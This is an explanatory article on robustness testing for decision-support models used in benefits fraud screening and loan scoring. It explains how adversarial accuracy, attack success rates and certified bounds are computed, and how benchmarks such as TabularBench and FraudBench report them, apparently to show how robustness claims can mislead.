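# Robustness testing and adversarial accuracy as safety evidence for decision-support models

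## What robustness tests measure

Robustness testing measures how often a model's answers stay right when testers change its inputs or the conditions it works under. Much of the method was developed in image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Developers seeking approval for models that help public bodies, banks and hospitals deal with people now report the same kind of figure, for example that a model kept most of its answers under test. The value of that figure depends on what the testers changed, whether anyone could make the same change in real life, and which cases the testers counted.

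A decision-support model produces a score, ranking or summary for a person or office that makes the decision. For example, a benefits office might receive 10,000 claims a month and have enough staff to check 500. A model uses the fields of each claim (declared income, rent, household size, past payments) to estimate how likely the claim is to contain something wrong, then ranks the claims by that estimate. Staff check the top 500, so the ranking determines which claims are checked, even though the model doesn't grant or refuse any of them.

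The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability of fraud in requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to its December 2025 public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and also receives requests from a control group, so they can infer little about the score from a referral alone. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was also trialling a model to help staff choose which existing claims to review. Both are administrative models, meaning decision-support models that work on an office's records.

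### Mistakes, lies and newcomers

A model can misjudge a claim because somebody mistyped a figure, because somebody lied, or because the claim, though accurate, comes from a kind of claimant who was rare in the model's training data. A tester can therefore check separately whether the model stays accurate under random error, deliberate manipulation, and a change in the population.

The British benefit accounts give a sense of how common the first two are. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP estimates that in 2025-26 it overpaid £6.8 billion through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' errors and £1.1 billion through officials' errors. These sums measure wrong payments, not model failures, but DWP's distinction between fraud and claimant error is useful here. In both, the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information or failed to report a change,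 and DWP classes the case as fraud if it suspects fraudulent intent.

The same wrong number on a claim form can be an accident or an attack. A tired claimant who types 1,200 for 2,100 is not thinking about how the office scores claims, while a manipulator looks for the number that helps. A tester imitates the tired claimant by altering fields at random and counting how often the model's answer stays the same, but has to search for the most damaging alteration to imitate the manipulator. A model can do well on the random test and badly on the search, because harmful combinations of values may be so rare that random changes hardly ever produce them.

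Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and those it is used on. A change in the population can cause it without any false entries. Spending on Universal Credit, for example, rose from £65.3 billion to £79.2 billion in a single year, which the National Audit Office attributes to new claimants and to the transfer of people from older benefits. A model fitted to earlier claimants may then be applied to many people unlike them, even if everyone filled in the form honestly and correctly.

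Researchers often divide robustness into adversarial robustness, which covers deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which covers all other changes. The second category is too broad for a benefits office because it combines problems that need different responses. A better form might prevent a typing error but not a change in who applies, which the office will probably notice only by following outcomes over time.

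### Robustness of what, and to what

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking about these as "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The article is about the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't settle how to measure robustness.

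Two studies of medical image classifiers show why it matters which change a robustness test covers. One classifier detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American images as well. Both teams used the same statistic to measure how well the classifier separated sick from healthy before and after the change, and both could call the result robustness. But a hospital worried about a new patient population would learn almost nothing from the kidney study.

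A model can keep its accuracy under attack and still fail at its job, so accuracy can be a terrible measure for a robustness test. The choice of measure is easy to overlook because accuracy seems the obvious one. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of card transactions of which only 0.17% are fraudulent. A program that labels every transaction legitimate would be right 99.83% of the time on that set. No attack could lower that score, because no alteration could change the program's answer. But the program would catch no fraud, so its stability would be worthless.

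The imaginary benefits office might need the share of wrong claims that the model catches to hold steady, or the number of honest claimants it sends for checking. It might also care about the list as a whole, because the model ranks claims and only the top 500 are checked. If one claimant pushes a wrong claim down to place 501, someone else's claim moves into the checked group even though that person's record hasn't changed.

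Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, ask for a robustness claim specific enough that evidence could count against it. The claim names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the pass mark, and the conditions. For the benefits office, it might be that this version of the claims model stays right on at least 80% of test claims when any two self-declared amounts are off by up to 5%. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues also warn that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under others. Meeting the 80% mark would not show how the model handles a 20% error or next year's applicants.

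### The formula

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases that the model gets right. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of test cases that it still gets right under attack. A perturbation is a change made to an input to test the model, and an attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that produces a wrong answer.

Before running a robustness test, testers have to fix a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can change and by how much. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On knowledge, the extremes are the white-box attacker, who has the model's full internals, and the black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A benefit claimant usually has less to work with than either, because they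 see a decision, never a score, and in DWP's scheme they cannot tell whether a model was involved. They may, however, apply again after a refusal, which slowly gives them a second input. White-box tests are still informative for a benefits office as a worst case.

With the threat model in place, adversarial accuracy has an exact definition:

$$
\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in A(x_i) \,\big]
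$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, $x_i$ is the record of case $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. $A(x_i)$ is the set of all versions of the record that the threat model allows, including the original, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer to version $x'$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Adversarial accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the model gets every allowed version of it right, because an attacker needs only one version that fails. Suppose a tester tries a hundred random versions of a claim and the model gets 99 of them right. That claim adds 0.99 to an average over random changes, but it adds 0 to adversarial accuracy if the version the model got wrong is in the allowed set.

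Adversarial accuracy depends on the set $A$ as well as on the model. If $A$ contains only the original record, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of models with built-in guarantees, points out. Enlarging $A$ can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. Anyone can therefore raise a model's adversarial accuracy without improving the model, by restricting the attacker to a smaller set.

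### One test, several percentages

In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 past claims for which the office knows the right answer. The model gets 850 right. The testers attack those 850 and, for 255 of them, find an allowed change that makes the model's answer wrong. The model's answer stays right on the remaining 595.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
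| Adversarial accuracy | 595 of 1,000 | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate | 255 of 850 | 30% |
| Right answers that held | 595 of 850 | 70% |
| Wrong after the attack, all cases | 405 of 1,000 | 40.5% |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack produces the intended wrong answer. It links accuracy without an attack to accuracy under attack. If a model answers 85% of cases correctly and attacks on those cases succeed 30% of the time, 70% of the correct answers hold, and accuracy under attack is 85% × 70% = 59.5%.

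Each line of this table is accurate, but some can mislead when reported alone. A brochure might lead with 85% accuracy and mention that attacks "succeeded in only 30% of attempts". A reader who subtracts 30 from 100 will conclude that the model is right 70% of the time under attack. The correct figure is 59.5%, because the 30% is calculated without the 150 claims that the model got wrong before any attack.

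Researchers do not all count cases the same way, which makes this worse. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that work on tables of data, and defines the attack success rate as the share of all generated attack inputs that the model gets wrong. If testers attacked all 1,000 claims and the 150 that the model had already got wrong stayed wrong, that definition would yield 40.5%. The review notes that attack success and adversarial accuracy add up to 100% only if both refer to the same attacked cases and the model got all of those cases right before the attack. Denominators can also differ within a single paper. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a robustness figure for initially correct cases beside a second accuracy figure for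 all cases, and cautions readers about the difference.

The table also doesn't show which way the 255 answers flipped. The attack might have made 235 sound claims look suspicious and 20 bad ones look sound, or 20 sound claims look suspicious and 235 bad ones look sound, and the percentages would be identical. The office would waste a lot of checking in the first case and pay out a lot of money in error in the second.

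### Why an attack flatters and a proof undersells

Testers cannot compute the formula by trying every possible alteration. If a claimant can alter ten fields and each can take a hundred values, a single claim has $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, versions. Testers therefore search only some of the versions and can miss one that causes an error.

Projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, searches for an altered input that the model gets wrong. At each step, it works out which small change to the input would most increase the model's error, makes that change, and pulls the input back if it has left the allowed set. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that a typical image needed only three steps before an undefended classifier got it wrong. Some images need thousands, so a tester who stops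 after ten steps will record those images as having withstood the attack.

This is why an attack gives only an upper limit on adversarial accuracy. The 255 flipped claims are established failures because the testers can produce the altered record for each one. The testers know only that this attack, with this much computing time, didn't flip the other 595. If a better attack flipped 40 more, the reported figure would fall from 59.5% to 55.5%, even though the model hadn't changed. A high figure can therefore mean either a strong model or a weak attack.

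For some models and some sets of allowed changes, a program called a verifier can prove that no allowed version of a record alters the model's answer, including versions that nobody has tried. This is called certified robustness. Suppose a verifier proves this for 520 of 1,000 test claims, and the model gets all 520 right. Adversarial accuracy is then at least 52% against any attack within the allowed set, including attacks not yet invented. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that a figure from attacks holds only for the attacks that the testers ran, while a verified figure holds against any attacker within the stated limits.

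Formal verification errs toward understating robustness. Many verifiers reduce computation by analyzing a simplified, looser approximation of the model, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a verifier using a loose approximation can fail to certify robust inputs. A low certified figure can therefore reflect either a fragile model or an imprecise verifier.

Together, the attack and the verifier give upper and lower bounds on adversarial accuracy. In the example, it lies between 52% and 59.5%, and the gap consists of the 75 claims that the attack could not break and the verifier could not prove safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy for the same models, so readers can see how wide the gap is for each. Approval documents would be better if they did the same. Even a narrow range applies only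 to the example's 1,000 claims and the set of changes tested, and does not bound accuracy under distribution shift.

### Records are not pictures

The usual threat model for images allows a tiny change to every pixel. A picture of a cat altered in this way still looks like a cat, so the right answer doesn't change and any new answer from the model is a mistake. In administrative records, each field means something, so even a small change can alter the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which one entry changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change by number of fields, but it may change the correct decision from approval to refusal, in which case the model should change its answer too.

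The formula obscures this difficulty by holding the right answer, $y_i$, fixed while the record varies. That is correct if the altered record represents a lie or a mistake, since entitlement depends on the facts and they haven't changed, but wrong if it represents a real change in circumstances. Testers who alter records have to say which kind of change they are representing. Few seem to do so. Of the 53 studies in the review, 44 considered whether an altered record would be valid, but only 6 considered whether it kept its meaning.

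Many alterations could never reach the model. An applicant can misstate an income but cannot edit a credit agency's files. A realistic test therefore makes only feasible changes, which leave the record valid under the rules of its domain, and alters only mutable fields, which the person described in the record can influence. Attacks borrowed from image research are not limited in either way. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack altered a field that should mark one category out of several and produced values as high as 247,739.

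When a model fails on a record, somebody bears the consequences. Under DWP's scheme, if the model flags a legitimate request for an advance and an employee then approves it, the payment typically arrives a day later than for a request approved automatically. A full review of a claim is harder on the claimant, and according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK, only 21% of such reviews find a payment error. Robustness research seldom measures these consequences. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one study for measuring an attack by the money the bank lost, but even that measure omits the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

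The effect of a flipped score also depends on whether an official reviews the request. DWP describes the human decision as the ultimate safeguard, and it is a safeguard for flagged requests, because an employee who reads the file can recognise a wrong score without knowing what the score was. But the department's comparison with requests "approved automatically" implies that some pass without this check. An employee can therefore correct the error when a sound request wrongly scores high, but a fraudulent request that wrongly scores low may reach nobody unless the control group or another fraud check picks it up. A tester would need to know which way each of the 255 claims in the example flipped, and what the employee on duty would have done with it, to work out how many people would be wrongly paid or wrongly refused.

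## Loan scoring: measuring adversarial accuracy on financial records

Credit scoring is a good example for following a robustness test from start to finish because the data are public and most people know roughly what the fields mean. One widely used dataset contains more than a million past loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender (a platform that matches borrowers with individual lenders). Researchers train a model on these loans to predict whether a borrower will repay, using the information available when they apply, and then test how easily a borrower could mislead it.

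### Preparing the loans

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, prepared a version of the file that later tests build on. The raw file has 151 fields per loan. The team kept only loans with a final outcome, either fully paid or charged off (written off by the lender as a loss). They also removed every field that the lender could not have known when the borrower applied, such as money recovered after a default, which would reveal the outcome. They warn that most ready-made versions of the file contain such leaks, which make the prediction trivial. Their version has 47 inputs, with 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing, and a fifth of the loans are charged off.

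Lending Club approved every loan in the file, including the charged-off ones that the research papers call "rejected" because a good model would reject them. Tests on the file therefore cover only applicants who passed the lender's existing checks.

### Mutable fields and the instalment rule

Next, the testers decide what a borrower could change. Simonetto and colleagues froze the 19 fields that Lending Club controls and let the others move between the lowest and highest values in the training data. They also wrote down ten rules that tie fields to one another. One of them is the repayment formula, which links the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the term in months $T$:

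$$
I = L \cdot \frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}
$$

A loan of 10,000 for 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about 332, since $1.01^{36}$ is about 1.4308 and 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.4308 / 0.4308 is about 332. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,500 with the term and rate unchanged, the instalment has to fall to about 316. A record that still shows 332 a month is impossible, and a simple check would reject it before the model scored it.

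Attacks from image research ignore the rules that link fields in a loan record. They treat the amount and the instalment as unrelated numbers and change each in whichever direction misleads the model. When Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on 4,000 charged-off loans, it fooled their neural network on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was valid, so the attack's success rate was 0%. Repairing the records afterwards with a mathematical solver also failed, because either the repaired record no longer fooled the network or the solver found no valid record close enough. A search that applied the rules from the start found valid records that fooled the same network for 97.48% of the loans.

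Changing the loan amount can also change the right answer, which the test treats as fixed. A borrower who asks for 9,500 instead of 10,000 is requesting a different loan with lower payments, without misstating anything, and someone who defaulted on the larger loan might have repaid the smaller one. The test still counts approving the smaller loan as an error, because the only outcome on file is for the original. Some successful attacks on this dataset may therefore be cases where the model was right to change its answer.

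### How the combined attack works

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined two attacks that make only changes the rules allow in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They cap the total change to a record, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each field, at 0.5. If every field runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 set-up, a borrower could change one field by half its range or four fields by a quarter each.

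The first stage adapts projected gradient descent, which changes the record in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. At each step it subtracts a penalty from that error for every broken rule. For the instalment rule, the penalty is the gap between the stated instalment and the correct one, so the impossible loan above would incur a penalty of about 16.6. The attack then overwrites any field that can be calculated from the others, such as the instalment. It takes ten steps and tries two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby.

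Loans that withstand the first stage go to a slower second stage, which needs no gradient. The program makes many copies of the loan, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, the smallest changes, and the fewest broken rules. It repeats this for 100 generations. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same two-stage attack to a newer kind of model, which is pre-trained on many tables before it is used on a new one.

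The scoring rules affect adversarial accuracy as much as the search does. The testers attack only charged-off loans that the model already flags as bad. If the attack fails or produces an invalid record, the loan counts as a correct answer, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust.

The results for one neural network, TabTransformer, on the loan data give an idea of how much better:

| Attack | Charged-off loans still caught |
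|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The team's 2021 gradient attack | 69.5% |
| An earlier search attack (BF*) | 61.1% |
| New gradient stage alone | 27.1% |
| Search stage alone | 10.7% |
| Both stages | 7.9% |

A lender that had run only the 2021 gradient attack would have truthfully reported that the model lost no accuracy. That attack already accounted for the rules, so an attack must also search well to be an adequate test.

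Simonetto and colleagues got below 7.9% by repeating the combined attack with different caps on the change. For TabTransformer, the share of loans still caught fell from 23.8% at a cap of 0.25 to 7.9% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 1, then rose to 7.1% at 5. True adversarial accuracy cannot rise when larger changes are allowed, so the search must have missed misleading records that it had found at a smaller cap. For another architecture, STG, the figure rose from 38.5% to 48.9% as the cap grew, so at the largest cap it overstated adversarial accuracy by at least ten points.

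Attacks have also kept improving. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports gains of 2.90% to 47.90% in attack success rate over the strongest earlier method. Its attack looks for a single change that works on many records, which seems more like how a trick would spread among applicants than calculating a separate change for each one. It can also learn validity rules from the data when none are specified.

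### Adversarial training and TabularBench

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Instead of fitting the model only to the records as they are, the developer runs an attack on the training records and fits the model to the altered versions, with the original right answers attached. In symbols, the developer looks for the settings $\theta$ that solve

$$
\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big)
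$$

The inner part finds the most damaging allowed version of each record, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible on those versions. In practice, the inner part is only as good as the attack the developer uses.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the first large benchmark of this defence for models that work on tables. It tests more than 200 models against the combined attack on five datasets, which cover loans, phishing addresses, malware, hostile network traffic and survival in intensive care. The models are neural networks of five architectures, with and without adversarial training and with various kinds of synthetic training data. Among models with ordinary training, accuracy without an attack barely predicted accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.15 on the loan data. With adversarial training, the correlation rose to 0.76.

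The benchmark's main table gives clean and robust accuracy. Because the testers attack only charged-off loans, "clean accuracy" on the loan data means recall, the share of charged-off loans that the model flags when nobody alters anything. The appendix confirms this, since TabTransformer's 69.5% clean accuracy nearly matches the 69.9% recall listed there. Its accuracy over all loans is 63.3%. The table below combines the two sets of figures for models trained without synthetic data.

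| Architecture | Ordinary training: bad loans caught, clean / attacked | Adversarial training: bad loans caught, clean / attacked | Plain accuracy on all loans after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% | 59.0% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% | 62.8% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% | 65.1% |
| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% | 78.8% |
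| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 79.9% |

Training on altered records raised the share of bad loans that TabTransformer caught under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. Much of this improvement is real, since the developers altered the training records using projected gradient descent but tested the model against the stronger combined attack.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered bad loans from 69.5% to 73.9%, but plain accuracy over all loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. Going by the precision and recall in the appendix, the share of repaying borrowers whom the model wrongly flagged rose from about 38% to about 45%. Part of the gain came from flagging more people, and the table's accuracy figures cover only bad loans, so they omit borrowers who were wrongly flagged. A model that flagged every applicant would score 100% on this measure, with or without an attack. One version of TabNet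 in the appendix flags essentially everyone, catching every bad loan, and has a plain accuracy of 20.1%.

The same thing seems to have happened, less completely, on the phishing data. Adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, the best result of any architecture in that comparison. Its accuracy without an attack was 70.0%, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. Simonetto and colleagues publish the figures needed to see this, but only in the appendix.

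Adversarial training ruined two of the five architectures on the loan data, STG and TabNet. Before it, STG was the only architecture with much resistance, with 53.6% accuracy under attack. Afterwards, even without an attack, STG caught only 15.6% of bad loans and TabNet caught none. VIME remained usable but gained little. Reviewers therefore learn very little about the result when a developer writes "we used adversarial training" in an approval document.

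### Why plain accuracy misleads, and what PR-AUC measures

The last column of the table shows that the two ruined models have the highest plain accuracy. About 80% of loans in the file end in repayment, so TabNet scores 79.9% by approving everybody. The distortion is far worse for card fraud, which makes up 0.17% of transactions, but even when defaults are a fifth of cases, a useless model can have higher accuracy than a working one.

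Researchers who study fraud therefore tend to use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and recall is the share of bad cases that the model flags. Flagging more cases raises recall but tends to lower precision. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it reflects the whole ranking and doesn't depend on the lender's cutoff.

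Suppose a model ranks ten loans from most to least risky, and the two bad loans come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first bad loan and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC, commonly computed as the average of these values, is 0.75. If the top-ranked borrower then alters the application and drops to eighth place, the other bad loan moves up to third. Precision is now 1/3 at third place and 2/8 at eighth, and PR-AUC falls to 0.29.

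A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of bad cases in the data, so the same score can mean different things on different datasets. A PR-AUC of 0.31 is far above the random baseline of about 0.002 for card fraud, but only modestly above the baseline of about 0.20 for Lending Club loans.

### Filtering out invalid records, or never producing them

FraudBench, the 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures the effect of the validity rules using four datasets: card transactions, online payments (IEEE-CIS), Lending Club loans and simulated card payments. Each comparison keeps the records, the model, the size of the allowed change and the random seed the same, and varies only how the test treats the rules. This isolates the effect of the rules much better than comparing results across papers.

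In the first version, the attack is not constrained by the rules for valid records, and every altered record counts. The second uses the same attack, but the testers discard invalid records afterwards. In the third, the attack repairs the record after each step by recalculating the instalment from the current amount, rate and term. The fourth also limits changes to what a borrower can influence (declared income, loan amount, purpose or term), which excludes the credit agency's records and the platform's internal scores.

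The results below are for the neural network, averaged over three runs. A "valid flip" is an altered record that changes the model's answer and passes all the rules.

| Test | Loans: valid flips | Loans: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Rules ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Invalid records filtered out afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 |
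| Rules built into the attack | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Rules and attacker's limits built in | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

On the loan data, filtering left 3.7 successful attacks, while an attack that followed the rules from the start found 2,832.3 under the same budget. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the file and kept a fifth of that, about 26,800 loans, for testing. If they attacked all of them, the rule-following attack succeeded on roughly one loan in ten, whereas the filtered test suggests about one in 7,000. The PR-AUC under attack was 0.105, well below the 0.20 of a random ranking.

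Restricting the attacker raised the number of successes on the loans because it made every flip valid, while the total number of flips barely changed. With only the instalment rule built in, 73.2% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,829 flips in total. With the borrower's limits added, there were 2,832.3 flips, all of them valid. Freezing the lender's fields stopped the attack from breaking the remaining rules, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total. The attack could still mislead the model by changing only the fields that a borrower controls.

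The payment data showed the opposite pattern. With the rules alone, there were about 198 flips, of which 93.7 (47.4%) were valid. Adding the attacker's limits cut the total to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between the fields that predict fraud and the fields that an attacker can change. On IEEE-CIS, much of the useful signal is in fields that the payment company controls and the attacker can't change. This suggests that relying more on fields applicants cannot alter would make a model harder to manipulate, although those fields may be poorer predictors or unfair to people with thin records.

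The IEEE-CIS figures have a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Models store a category such as card type as a row of zeros with a single 1. The repair step sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. Under the settings the paper describes, the attack can move each entry by at most 0.1, so the original category's entry stays the largest and the repair always restores it. The attack therefore can't change one card type into another, but real fraudsters can use a different card, so 4.3 may well be too low.

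The valid flips also include changes that make sound borrowers look risky, which no borrower would want. TabularBench attacks only bad loans, so its test is closer to what a dishonest applicant would do.

Ignoring the rules can thus make a robustness figure too low or too high. If testers count every altered record, including impossible ones, the model looks weaker than it is. On IEEE-CIS, its PR-AUC appeared to fall to 0.075, but a realistic attacker could only reduce it to 0.412. If testers discard the impossible records afterwards, or count them as failed attacks, the model looks stronger than it is, as happened with the loan data. Filtering measures how many records from one attack that ignores the rules happen to be valid. Someone filling in a real form produces valid records automatically, because the lender's software calculates the instalment.

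### Why the rankings changed

A lender choosing between models might care less about the exact figure than about which model comes out on top. Zeng and colleagues compared the neural network with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, and with an ensemble that averages several models' scores. Trees have no gradient to follow, so the team used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. (For tree models, researchers can sometimes replace the attack with a proof.)

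On IEEE-CIS, with the rules ignored, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432). On the loans, XGBoost ranked first with the rules ignored, and the ensemble ranked first after filtering.

Neither ranking deserves much trust. The first includes attacks that no real system would accept. The second probably measures how well the models perform when nobody is attacking, rather than their robustness, because the filter removes nearly all the attacks. In the earlier test on IEEE-CIS, the filter left no altered records, yet the filtered score was 0.433, exactly the clean score, so it appears to describe the original records. Under Square Attack, the neural network's filtered score was almost the same, at 0.432. The team did not run Square Attack with the rules built in,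 so there is no comparison of model types under realistic manipulation, which is what a lender would want.

FraudBench compares defences under the realistic test. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on attacked loans from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping extreme values, a simple safeguard that many offices could add, left it at 0.105. This is unsurprising because the clipping applied only to values more than three standard deviations from the average, and the attack moved values by a tenth of a standard deviation.

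### When the test attack matches the training attack

The defended model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly higher than the undefended model's 0.308 on unaltered loans. This should make a reader suspicious. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*.

They trained three kinds of model on up to 396,030 Lending Club loans and crossed several training attacks with several test attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and projected gradient descent takes 40 small ones. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that tips the model's answer. Salt-and-pepper noise ignores the model and throws some values to their minimum or maximum, like bad data entry. Each defended model trained on 80% unaltered and 20% altered loans. The team reports ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random repaid loan as safer than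 a random defaulted one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the transformer, the results include:

| Trained on | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| A mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM gave a score of 0.980 against FGSM but no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on the mixture gave the most even protection, and the same pattern held when the team repeated the study on loans from another platform, Prosper. A developer who trains and tests on one attack will therefore report a score that doesn't hold against other attacks.

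The 0.980 is suspicious because the model did better on manipulated applications than on honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and that the model partly learned to recognise the shift. The detailed results support this explanation. The FGSM-trained transformer caught 68.4% of defaulters when their records were unaltered and 94.4% when the attack had altered them. Its accuracy on repaid loans was 88.6% in both tests, which indicates that the attack did not alter those records. Because the shift appeared only on defaulters' records, the model could identify defaulters by detecting it. Many real applicants who would repay might also overstate their income, and a model trained this way could treat them as defaulters. DeepFool does not shift the fields by a fixed amount, and the team regards the smaller gains from training on it as more genuine.

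The data are also open to doubt. The models here reach a ROC AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered loans, against about 0.72 in TabularBench for the same lender. Differences in the selection of loans and fields might explain the gap, but it is so large that leakage of the kind Simonetto and colleagues warned about in 2021 is a real possibility. If a field reveals the outcome and the attack can't alter that field, the models will appear more robust than they are.

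### What a budget of 0.1 means in money

The studies disagree on what a borrower can change. Zeng and colleagues treat the loan amount and term as changeable. Niewzwaag and colleagues freeze both, so the instalment rule never applies, and instead let the attack alter income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, card use, purpose and postcode. The attack can raise income without lowering the debt ratio that depends on it. Card balances are arguably not self-reported, since a lender can usually look them up, and a borrower who pays one down has made a real improvement. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and don't fully reflect validity rules, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

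Both studies set the size of the allowed change at 0.1, but in different units. Zeng and colleagues measure it in standard deviations. The standard deviation of annual income is about $61,600 in the file that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, so in a similar file, the attack by Zeng and colleagues could move income by roughly $6,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues measure the change as a share of each field's range. Their incomes run from 0 to about $8.7 million before cleaning, so unless their filters removed the highest ones, 0.1 allows a change of up to $870,000, in a file where the median income is $64,000.

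Any loan officer would spot an income overstated by $870,000, but might miss a $6,000 overstatement without checking a payslip. Both changes fall within the perturbation budget, so the test treats them alike. It also treats lying about the loan's purpose, which costs nothing, like paying down card debt, which takes cash, though that difference in cost matters a great deal to real applicants.

Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a first stress test in standardised units and call for budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs. They also note that three runs may be too few for datasets with very little fraud, and that they haven't made a broad comparison with the combined attack. Simonetto and colleagues chose their distance measure because it is well established, and point out that nobody has checked the available measures against human judgement of what looks plausible.

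A developer can use a figure such as 70.3% or 0.316 to compare two versions of a model under the same test. To estimate its likely losses, a bank needs to know what each false entry would cost the applicant, how often staff would catch it, and how much the bank loses on a loan it should have refused.

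## Overturned robustness claims and the turn to proofs

On the loan data, a stronger attack exposed weaknesses that an earlier one had missed. Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen this happen many times. Between 2018 and 2020, three teams retested dozens of published defences, which are changes to a model or its training intended to help it resist attack. Most of the published figures for accuracy under attack fell, some to almost zero. Typically, the people who built a defence had also chosen the attack used to test it.

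### Three rounds of retesting

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers claimed their defences were robust against white-box attackers, who know everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on making the model's gradient useless to an attacker. The team broke six of these completely and one partly. They kept each paper's own limits on how far an image could change, so larger changes could not explain the lower robustness they found.

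Almost no developers in 2017 tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model and defence under test, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen recent defences they tested. They picked the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they didn't choose which results to publish based on whether the attacks succeeded.

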